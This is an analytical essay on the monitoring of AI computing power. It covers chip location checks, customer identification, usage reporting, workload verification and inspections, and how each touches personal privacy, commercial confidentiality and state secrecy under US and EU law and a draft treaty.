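# Personal Privacy, Trade Secrets and State Secrets in the Monitoring of AI Computing Power

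## What compute monitoring collects and whose information it exposes

Compute monitoring is any arrangement that lets a government, a treaty body or a rival state learn where AI chips are, who uses them or what they run. "Compute" here means the computing power used to train and run AI models. US officials already check where some exported chips end up. Most proposals for an international agreement on AI also depend on monitoring, because a state that limits its own AI development will want evidence that its rivals do the same.

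That evidence can concern a person who typed a question into a chatbot, a company that wants to hide its training methods from competitors, or an intelligence agency whose use of AI is itself a secret. The law protects these interests quite differently.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The most common type descends from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. Analysts usually measure computing power in units of one such chip, Nvidia's H100. Developers of leading models connect tens of thousands of chips in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share an owner or operator and run specialised AI hardware. The largest it knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis,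 Tennessee, holds the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s. Its computers draw 1,246 megawatts, enough power for a mid-sized city.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all of theirs over the internet from cloud providers. A chip's owner and its user are therefore often different firms, and much of the information in an owner's report is about its customers.

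In a training run, chips pass large amounts of data through a model and adjust its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the calculation a cloud provider would do for each customer: peak speed of a chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of activity × number of chips. For example, 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that peak, reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

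A compute threshold is a quantity of computation, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP and owners to report any cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A fixed threshold covers more models as training compute grows. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, March 2024) put three or four existing systems above the EU threshold, and Epoch AI has since identified 33.

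Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons to monitor chips even when the worry is about models. Compute is detectable because large AI data centres need conspicuous amounts of power and cooling. It is excludable because the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, whereas data, algorithms and weights are easy to copy and share. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, a handful of firms control the supply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used in production.

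Satellites reliably find facilities above roughly 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company but had found the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI had looked only for large sites. Satellites cannot show who rents the chips or what they are used to compute. Someone inside has to provide that information, willingly or under compulsion.

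### Five kinds of monitoring

The five kinds of monitoring below run roughly from least to most intrusive, but a badly designed version of a mild method can expose more than a careful version of a severe one. Avellar and Grunewald, who write about US export controls, rate most of them by the access they need. They call a method "not invasive" if it uses information that is already public or that the firm already reports, and "invasive" if it needs entry to the premises or sensitive information about operations. In their schemes, the information usually goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, or to a private auditor accredited by BIS.

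Location verification collects the least information. A chip replies to a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The check reveals the chip's cryptographic identity and the timing of its reply, but no code, data or weights leave the site. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip manufacturers run the servers and that BIS request periodic checks. They rate the method "not invasive", which seems right for a single chip. A register of all chips with their locations and owners is more revealing, because whoever keeps it can add up how much compute each company or state has at each site. Sastry and colleagues point out that cloud providers often publish little about the location and capacity of their large data centres.

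Customer identification, also known as know-your-customer, moves from the chip to the client. In the stricter version that Avellar and Grunewald propose for high-risk sales, the seller collects:

- the client's legal name, registration number and address;
- its parent companies, ultimate owners and their percentage holdings;
- the names of top executives, directors and large shareholders;
- the intended use and the location of the computers;
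- a statement that the use is not military.

The seller's compliance staff or an outside auditor checks the file against sanctions lists, often through a commercial screening service, and uploads the form and supporting documents to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald again rate this "not invasive". Their scale measures access to premises and proprietary information, so the rating does not reflect that some entries name individuals.

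To report usage totals, a provider compiles allocation logs and billing records, adds readings of utilisation or power draw where it has them, converts everything to FLOP and sends a figure for each customer to BIS or an auditor twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald call this "relatively invasive" and suggest confining it to heavy users in high-risk places. They also note that a customer could stay below a limit by splitting its work among several providers. To prevent this, they propose a platform on which cloud providers share information with one another, so the data would reach other companies as well as the government. A total does not disclose what a customer computed, but a rival who learns the size of a developer's training run can estimate what it would cost to match the resulting model.

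Workload verification tries to establish what the chips are computing, and how much information it exposes depends heavily on the method. The least revealing methods use meter readings. Chips that serve the public need constant internet traffic, while chips in training mostly read data stored nearby, so traffic patterns help to tell the two apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for measurements of power, heat and networking at declared sites, along with devices on the chips that would let the treaty's executive council switch them off if it could not verify compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that covers all the data entering or leaving a cluster and gives a verifier raw evidence of how the cluster used its compute. The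 most revealing methods have an inspector rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matches, which requires some trusted machine to have the code and the data. Sastry and colleagues warn that naive monitoring of workloads could be "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. Several designs aim to give the verifier an answer without revealing the underlying material.

For an on-site inspection under export controls, the company first sends its licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a floor plan or rack map, and its shipping logs. Inspectors then visit the site, compare a sample of serial numbers with the records, and take timestamped, geotagged photographs, which go into a BIS database. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald discuss, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, in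 a scheme that involved staging dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should physically test whether the equipment works, which would bring them into closer contact with the host's machines.

Inspections under a treaty could go further. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe inspectors who analyse the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs, and who visit AI developers to review code and interview staff. To protect trade secrets, they suggest limiting access so that inspectors can rule out a forbidden training run without learning exactly what the host is doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspection has the strongest precedent of any verification method and is ready for use now, but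 it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who only counts serial numbers will learn less about the computing than a workload check would reveal, but inspection is still among the more intrusive methods because a visitor may notice things the host did not mean to declare.

The sensitivity of a usage report depends as much on who receives it as on what it contains. A report that stays with BIS gives the US government information about companies that mostly fall under its own laws, while the same report sent to a treaty body could inform a military rival. The eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared lean towards methods that reveal one state's hardware to another. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and five include reports on compute use, but only two require cloud providers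 to identify their customers.

### Three interests that the law keeps apart

Personal privacy is an individual's interest in controlling information about himself or herself. Commercial confidentiality is a firm's interest in keeping valuable information from competitors. State secrecy is a government's interest in hiding its military, intelligence and other sensitive activities. In everyday speech, people call all three privacy, and in 2011 a large company asked the US Supreme Court to do the same.

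The case, *FCC v. AT&T*, began when a trade association of AT&T's competitors asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for records of an investigation into the company. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. According to the Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rejects Argument that Corporations Have “Personal Privacy” Interests* (2011), the FCC withheld some material under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The FCC also protected individuals under Exemption 7(C), which covers law-enforcement records whose release would invade "personal privacy". AT&T argued that Exemption 7(C) should protect it too, because the Act defines "person" to include corporations and "personal" must therefore include them. An appeals court agreed.

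The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Chief Justice Roberts observed that an adjective's meaning can differ greatly from that of its related noun ("crabbed" handwriting has little to do with crabs) and that people often use "personal" to mean the opposite of business-related. He wrote that "personal privacy" suggests "a type of privacy evocative of human concerns". The Court also noted that Congress had already written an exemption that plainly covered companies' commercial information, and had used different words there. The ruling applies only to the phrase "personal privacy" in that Act, and companies keep other protections, such as the constitutional right against unreasonable searches of their premises.

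European law distinguishes personal data from company data more explicitly. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, meaning a human being, and its preamble excludes data about companies as such. It therefore covers the name of the employee who signed for a company's computing bill, but not the bill itself. The Regulation also does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, so it gives a defence ministry no protection.

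Firms must rely on trade-secret law instead. Under the US federal definition, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A 2016 EU directive uses much the same test. A trade secret loses its protection once it becomes generally known, whereas a medical record remains personal data even after a leak. A firm may also lose its right by disclosing the secret to someone who has no duty of confidence.

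Governments protect their own secrets by classifying them. The executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009 allowed an authorised official to classify information under government control if it fell within listed subjects, such as military plans and intelligence activities, and if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The Freedom of Information Act's first exemption covers such material. The government that holds the information therefore also decides whether it is secret. Other states have their own secrecy laws, and a foreign inspector who thinks a host has classified too much has no ordinary court in which to challenge the decision.

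One record can fall under all of these rules at once. Suppose a cloud provider reports that a defence ministry rents 20,000 chips, and the report names the officer in charge. The name is personal data, the contract is commercially confidential, and the ministry's computing capacity may be a state secret. Removing the name would satisfy data protection law but still expose the contract and the ministry's capacity.

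Without special technical protection for secrets, monitoring could reveal the following:

| Kind of monitoring | Personal privacy | Commercial confidentiality | State secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Almost nothing, unless an individual owns the chips | Number of chips at each site | Existence and size of government sites |
| Customer identification | Names and holdings of directors and owners | Customer lists, ownership, planned uses | Agencies and contractors that rent compute |
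| Usage totals | Little, where the customers are organisations | Size and timing of training runs | Growth or sudden surges in government computing |
| Workload verification | Users' conversations and personal records, if the verifier sees content | Code, training data, methods, possibly weights | Purpose of military or intelligence work |
| On-site inspection | Identities and statements of staff | Equipment, layout, records, security measures | The same, plus weak points of sensitive sites |

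A safeguard for one kind of information, such as trade secrets, may do nothing to protect personal data or state secrets. The question is which of these exposures makes people, firms and states resist monitoring.

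## Whether monitoring AI compute spares individuals

Defenders of compute monitoring often say that it covers a small number of very large machines and leaves ordinary people alone. Sastry and colleagues make a careful version of this argument, presenting it as a condition on how governments should act. Their first safeguard is to exclude consumer computers, and chips with no special use in AI, from the rules, so that governments watch only industrial-scale computing. The argument holds for as long as the rules stay that narrow.

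### The argument from scale

Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Manufacturers make many more of them now, but even a tenfold rise would bring them only to 1 in 40,000 if production of other chips stayed the same. A regulator can also pick out the relevant customers by the type of chip they rent, how the chips are connected and the hours they use, without looking at their work. Requiring cloud providers to identify only the direct buyers of large amounts of AI computing would place almost no burden on consumers' privacy, although the US version still drew privacy objections.

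The number of chips shows how many devices a government would leave alone, but it is a poor guide to how many people's information passes through the ones it monitors. A phone usually serves one person, while a chip in a data centre processes data for many unrelated users in turn. A training set may also hold records about people who have never used the model.

Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy and leaks of strategic and commercial information as separate risks. They reason that because people now do almost everything with the help of computers, any view into computing could expose private matters. They add in a footnote that most of the measures they discuss are aimed at corporate developers rather than consumers. This is a reason to expect little harm to individuals, but it does not reduce the risk of leaks, because the corporate developers are the ones with commercial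 information to lose.

### What a large training run costs

The argument from scale depends on the price of computing power. The revoked US order of 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that this much cloud computing would cost at least $100 million, which put it beyond any consumer, university laboratory or start-up. In their footnote, however, they calculated the price of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is an estimate of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and only a fifth of the threshold.

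The cost of a training run can be recalculated by dividing its total FLOP by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. Sastry and colleagues assume an H100 with a peak of 990 teraFLOP (990 × 10^12 operations) a second, running at 30% of that peak, which gives about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours and, at their price of $5.60 an hour, costs about $520 million. The published figure comes from the smaller run, which takes 19 million chip-hours and costs about $105 million. Reaching the threshold therefore costs about five times what they said, which strengthens their case that it is beyond a private person's means.

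Prices have fallen since. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions among specialist AI cloud firms was $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The same run would cost about $256 million at the first price and $330 million at the second, and each ten-cent drop in the hourly price would reduce the total by about $9 million. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because the $5.60 was an estimate of what Amazon charged customers who reserved chips for three years. Prices were still changing, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of supply.

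How efficiently a developer uses the chips matters even more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, and chips running at half their peak speed. It calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Under them, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $77 million at the October transaction price. A well-funded start-up can raise that much, but almost no private person can, so the original claim still holds as far as personal privacy is concerned.

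The claim that monitoring compute spares individuals is weaker at lower thresholds. The same executive order set a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design a weapon. By the method above, 10^23 FLOP cost about $520,000 at the old price and costs about $260,000 now. A university laboratory could pay that out of a research grant. Whether a rule covers only industrial-scale computing therefore depends on which danger the government wants to prevent.

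### The civil-liberties case

Civil-liberties lawyers ask what a government may lawfully demand, even if the demand affects few people. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Lu (2025) thinks it is probably lawful to demand usage totals and account details from US cloud providers, but constitutionally doubtful to demand a customer's code, data or model, which the customer may have encrypted.

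The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Courts generally treat a government intrusion as a search if it violates an expectation of privacy that they consider reasonable. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that telephone users have no such expectation about the numbers they dial, because the telephone company records those numbers for its own business. Lu compares chip-hours, usage logs and payment details to those numbers. Lu compares a customer's stored data to the conversations, which the ruling did not cover. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, in which a chip processes data inside a sealed part of the hardware that the cloud company cannot read. Customers who pay for these services have plainly tried to keep their data private.

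The courts have not settled whether that is enough. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in a code or a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the police from translating. Lu answers that nobody can guess a modern key, and that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital records. In *Riley v. California* (2014) it required a warrant to search a phone's contents, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it treated phone companies' location records as different from ordinary business records. Courts have also differed on the effect of terms of service. One federal court held that a man had consented to a search of his cloud folders by accepting Microsoft's terms, but an appeals court held that an internet provider's terms did not remove its customers' privacy in their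 email. Lu expects the large cloud providers' terms to favour the customer, because they promise customers control over their own data.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but Amazon may search for its own reasons unless the government has in effect made it an agent. The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires Google to report such images when it finds them but does not require it to search for them, and an appeals court held for that reason that Google was not acting for the state. By analogy, Lu thinks a cloud provider could report training runs it already knows about and remain a private party. If a rule required it to search customers' files for dangerous models, a court might well treat it as a government agent. The legally safest rule is therefore one that requires reporting but not searching, under which a provider that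 never looks has little to report. Lu acknowledges that monitoring may be less useful if regulators receive less information.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts generally allow the government to require companies to disclose uncontroversial commercial facts if the burden is not excessive. The amount of computing a customer used in March would qualify as such a fact. But a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required providers to make judgements about foreign customers, such as whether a customer's model could help hackers. Lu expects courts to examine that kind of duty more strictly.

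If a provider cannot read its customers' data, the government would have to order it to write software that can. Lu's boldest argument is that such an order would compel speech, because code can express ideas and the provider would be contradicting its own public promises. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted software to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to a gunman in San Bernardino, California. The FBI got into the phone by other means, and the court never ruled on the objection. The speech argument looks weaker than the argument about searches. Courts distinguish code that expresses something from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool seems to be the second kind. Lu replies that encryption is closely tied to a company's stated views on privacy, but by that reasoning a great many product features would count as speech.

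The precedents mostly concern individuals, such as phone users, drivers, and suspects whose email or cloud folders the police wanted to read. In a lawsuit over monitoring at 10^26 FLOP, the customer would instead be a company defending its data and models, and the provider would be Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Lu points out that training data often contains identifiable information, especially in health and finance. But the people described in it do not hold the encryption keys, and because Fourth Amendment rights are personal, a patient would usually struggle to challenge a search of a hospital's cloud account. At this scale, legal rules developed in cases about individuals would mainly protect commercial secrets, and individuals would benefit when their interests matched the company's.

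Monitoring that protects personal privacy can still expose trade secrets. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) expect privacy rights to be an obstacle to monitoring within the United States, and they ask, as a single question, whether it would violate personal privacy or proprietary interests. They suggest that software built into AI chips should record only a few critical facts, such as the model's weights at intervals or whether a run has passed a threshold, and should leave the training data alone. This would protect the people whose records are in the training data, but it would also give the regulator copies of the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable assets. They expect companies to resist even a system that reveals no private information.

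### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators have tried to protect people's right to own and use computing resources. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, was the first state law of its kind, and legislators in New Hampshire have proposed a similar guarantee. Under the Montana law, any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use these resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to the strictest test that American courts apply.

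The Act treats computing as a matter of property and free expression, and it protects owning and using machines more clearly than it protects keeping their use secret. If Montana capped the number of AI chips its residents could own, the Act would clearly apply. It might not apply to a duty to report a yearly total, because the owner could go on computing as before. A data centre owner can invoke the Act as easily as a hobbyist can.

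The state law has limited practical reach because it binds the state and its local governments and cannot override a valid federal law or treaty. It is more interesting as evidence that some opposition to controls on computing comes from a belief in the freedom to own and use machines, which would remain even if monitoring exposed no secrets.

### How thresholds could come down to individuals

As computing gets cheaper, the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls, but slowly. The hourly price of an H100 roughly halved between the 2024 estimate and October 2026. If it kept halving at that pace, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run would still take about two decades to fall to $1 million.

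Better training methods reduce costs much faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff who drafted the superintelligence treaty cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, and with no change in chip prices, abilities that cost $256 million to produce today would cost about $1 million in five years. A government that wanted to keep monitoring those abilities would have to lower its threshold every year.

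Sastry and colleagues point out that the most advanced models are likely to need ever more computing, even as any given ability gets cheaper to achieve. A government that cares only about the leading developers can therefore keep its computing threshold high or even raise it. The danger to individuals comes from rules that try to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of ability.

The draft treaty is a rule of that kind, so its thresholds are low. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 would have to report it in advance and get approval. The table compares these limits with the American and European ones, using the October price of $2.74 and assuming chips run at 30% of their peak. The last column shows how long each run would take on 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

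| Training compute | Rule | Cost to rent | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | US reporting threshold of 2023, now revoked | $256 million | 667 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU threshold for extra duties | $26 million | 67 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on new training | $2.6 million | 7 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models; US threshold of 2023 for biological models | $260,000 | 8 months |
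| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty: advance report and approval | $26,000 | 24 days |

Many individuals could afford a run in the bottom row. A run that needs international approval would cost about as much as a new car. On the drafters' own, more efficient assumptions, it would take 16 chips about a week and cost less than $8,000. The drafters say hobbyists would not cross this threshold by accident, which is probably true, but a doctoral student or an enthusiast with savings could easily do so deliberately.

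The draft treaty would also require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The American order of 2023 set a threshold more than 6,000 times as high, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s. The drafters chose 16 partly because individuals rarely own that many, and they add that a few old games consoles at home would not exceed the limit. They also say that the limit might have to fall to 8.

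The text sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which 54 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed. Governments would also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of chips, to detect anyone assembling a larger cluster. Someone who bought two H100s could therefore come to the government's attention while staying far below the limit.

The definition of a cluster matters most for decentralised training, in which computers in many places train one model over the internet. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to train a model on large numbers of scattered gaming processors, but saw no fundamental reason why it should remain so. That November the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on groups of data-centre chips spread over three continents. By the usual estimate the run took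 about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, above the draft treaty's approval threshold. Under the treaty's definition, chips count as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are. On a literal reading, a volunteer who lent a home computer to a large enough joint project would own part of a covered cluster, and the computer would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

The drafters recognize that if training methods kept improving at the historical rate, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years to give the same protection. They expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these machines and say that trying to would not be morally desirable. They would therefore ban research that makes training much more efficient or that would let people train advanced models outside monitored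 facilities.

This protects the owners of home computers but shifts the burden to a smaller group. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. Governments would check on those people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and the drafters concede that tracking researchers could serve an authoritarian government. The treaty would seriously intrude on the researchers' personal privacy, however few chips they owned.

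### Users' conversations in monitored data centres

Monitoring can also expose people who neither own nor rent AI chips. When someone asks a chatbot about an illness, the question goes to a data centre, where the chips that answer it may be of the same kind that train new models. To confirm that a cluster is not secretly training a model, an inspector has to establish that it is doing something else, which in many data centres is largely processing users' conversations.

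Under the draft treaty, existing services such as ChatGPT could continue only on chips whose use the parties can verify. Because the cluster limit is so low, practically all use of the large chatbots would be in monitored buildings. Readings of electricity, heat and network traffic would not reveal what anyone wrote. The operator could also connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for answering questions but too slow for training with the methods of 2025, so nobody would have to read users' messages to check for training.

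Rerunning a sample of the declared work reveals more about users, because the verifier would need the questions they typed. A footnote in the draft treaty says that the treaty's technical staff should get the information they need without access to sensitive material on the chips, such as military secrets or user data, but leaves how to do this to later work.

Training data raises the same difficulty more directly. Before approving a run above 10^22 FLOP, the treaty's staff could examine all the training data. The drafters expect this data to sometimes include names, health records and banking details, along with trade secrets and classified material. Staff would have supervised access, with a log of what they looked at and protections against copying. People whose information is in the data would have to rely on those procedures, because the rules would no longer keep staff from seeing it.

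Consolidation could remove a protection that some people have now. Suppose a hospital buys 20 H100s, which is over the limit, so that it can analyse patients' scans without sending them to an outside company. The drafters say that small clusters might have to move physically into larger data centres, where their owners could use them remotely. They consider this a modest burden because so many organisations already rent computing in the cloud. But the hospital would then have to send patients' scans out of the building, which it bought its own machines to avoid.

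Many AI companies already monitor users' conversations, for example to detect attempts to make biological weapons, and employees may read some of them. Treaty monitoring could also give access to a government or a foreign inspector. A person might object strongly to that even if they accept the company's access.

Individuals would be more exposed if the danger shifted from training new models to using existing ones. The draft treaty concentrates on training, and its drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing AI research enough to matter. Models have since become much better at such research, so that judgement may no longer hold. The drafters accept that controlling how models are used would require more invasive measures. A verifier would then need to know what users were asking the models to do, as well as whether the chips were training models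 or answering questions.

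## The case that firms bear the main cost

Leading AI developers cannot avoid compute monitoring by staying below the threshold, as private individuals usually can, because their products depend on training runs far above it. At that scale, nearly every report, register entry and inspection describes a company's affairs, including some details the company may keep even from most of its own staff.

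### What a firm could lose, and to whom

Sastry and colleagues point out that a developer may restrict the details a regulator wants, such as the compute behind a model, to a small group of employees. Once officials have them too, the details are held by more people and computers, so there are more ways for them to leak.

The damage depends on who gets the information. A competitor that learns the size of another company's training run can act on it at once, and no court can take that knowledge away. Stolen weights are less useful to a competitor, because a service built on them would invite a lawsuit that could take it off the market. A foreign intelligence service need not worry about lawsuits, and can use the weights itself or give them to its own country's developers.

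| Secret | Value to a competitor | Value to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The cost of matching a model; hints of the next release | How much compute its own developers need to catch up |
| Model design and training methods | Improvements to copy | The same, plus ways to manage with fewer chips |
| Weights | Little that it could lawfully sell | A working model without the cost of training |
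| Data-centre location and capacity | Expansion plans | Targets for spying or sabotage |
| Cloud customers and their plans | Clients to win over, products to anticipate | Companies and agencies worth hacking |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Some kinds of workload verification might give an outsider access to those weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses devices that would intercept the data passing between chips. In a training run, that data can include parts of the model and corrections to its weights. Both sides would vet the devices, and the data would be analysed confidentially. But Baker and colleagues expect that, without much more research, a determined state could get around such equipment. A developer could therefore end up hosting equipment that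 gives outsiders a new way to reach its most valuable asset, before anyone knew whether the equipment worked.

Cloud customers have a different worry, because some of them rent computers from their competitors. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic used mainly Amazon and Google in 2025 and added CoreWeave and SpaceX/xAI in 2026. Google and xAI both sell models that compete with Anthropic's. Each supplier knows how much computing it provides to Anthropic but has to guess at the rest. A regulator that added up usage figures from every provider would create a record of Anthropic's total, which none of those suppliers has today.

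Monitoring could also benefit some firms. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could check how buyers use exported chips, they might replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more abroad. Most of the extra revenue would go to companies that make or rent out chips, while much of the sensitive information would belong to the developers that use the chips.

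### What a rival can infer from one number

Suppose a developer reports a training run of 10^26 FLOP and nothing else. A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the chips work out how to correct it. If the model has N weights, which engineers also call parameters, and trains on D tokens, the total compute C is approximately:

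C = 6ND

To find both N and D, the rival needs a second equation. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers get the best model from a fixed amount of compute by using about 20 tokens for each parameter, so D = 20N. Substituting this into the first equation gives C = 120N², and therefore:

N = √(10^26 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.9 × 10^12

The rival concludes that the model has about 0.9 trillion parameters and learned from about 18 trillion tokens.

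This estimate is much less reliable now than it would have been in 2022. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, to test the method. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The first formula, which counts only the parameters in use, puts training at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A rival who knew only that total and applied the 2022 rule would guess 166 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which is more than four times the parameters in use and less than a quarter of the training data.

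DeepSeek had good reasons to depart from the rule. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token can be large without being slow. Developers also train small models on more data than the rule recommends, because a small model costs less to run. If the developer in the example had used DeepSeek's ratio of 400 tokens per active parameter, 10^26 FLOP would imply about 0.2 trillion active parameters and 82 trillion tokens.

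Post-training adds more uncertainty. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on tasks such as writing code and reward good results. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI put much of its effort on GPT-5 into this stage and used a smaller model than GPT-4.5. A reported total for both stages does not show how much computing power went into each.

However, a competitor often has other clues. It can use a commercial model's speed and price to roughly estimate N, the number of parameters the model uses at a time. It can then estimate the amount of data as C ÷ 6N, without relying on the 2022 rule. The reported total therefore reveals more to an expert competitor than to a member of the public.

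The size of the run also gives a rough budget, however the developer designed the model. Across Epoch AI's range of estimates for chip efficiency and rental prices, the run in the example would cost between $120 million and $560 million. Post-training by trial and reward uses the chips less efficiently, so the same number of operations costs about twice as much. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* implies that the whole research effort behind a model typically uses more than twice as much compute as the final run, measured by cost, so the size of the final run gives a competitor only a minimum budget. A government could use the same figure to decide how much to subsidise its own developers.

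### How much developers already keep secret

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training data and compute. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, US developers have not directly reported the training compute of their recent models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also withheld parameter counts, the size of their training data and the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models.

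*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their main model. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine questions about compute, and Google scored on one. The developers whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

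Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may hide their investment in compute because they see it as a competitive advantage. They also point out that IBM answered every question about data, compute and methods, so some of the secrecy must be a choice. That is fair, but IBM is a weak comparison because its Granite models are small and it does not compete with OpenAI or Google to train the largest ones. A firm that competes on scale reveals more to its rivals when it publishes how much compute it uses.

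Firms are more open about their total capacity, at least when the figure is impressive. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it had used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, and it estimated 1.9 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates from those figures and Nvidia's sales that OpenAI finished 2025 with the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a probable range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. A regulator's register would be more precise, but competitors already know roughly how much capacity OpenAI has.

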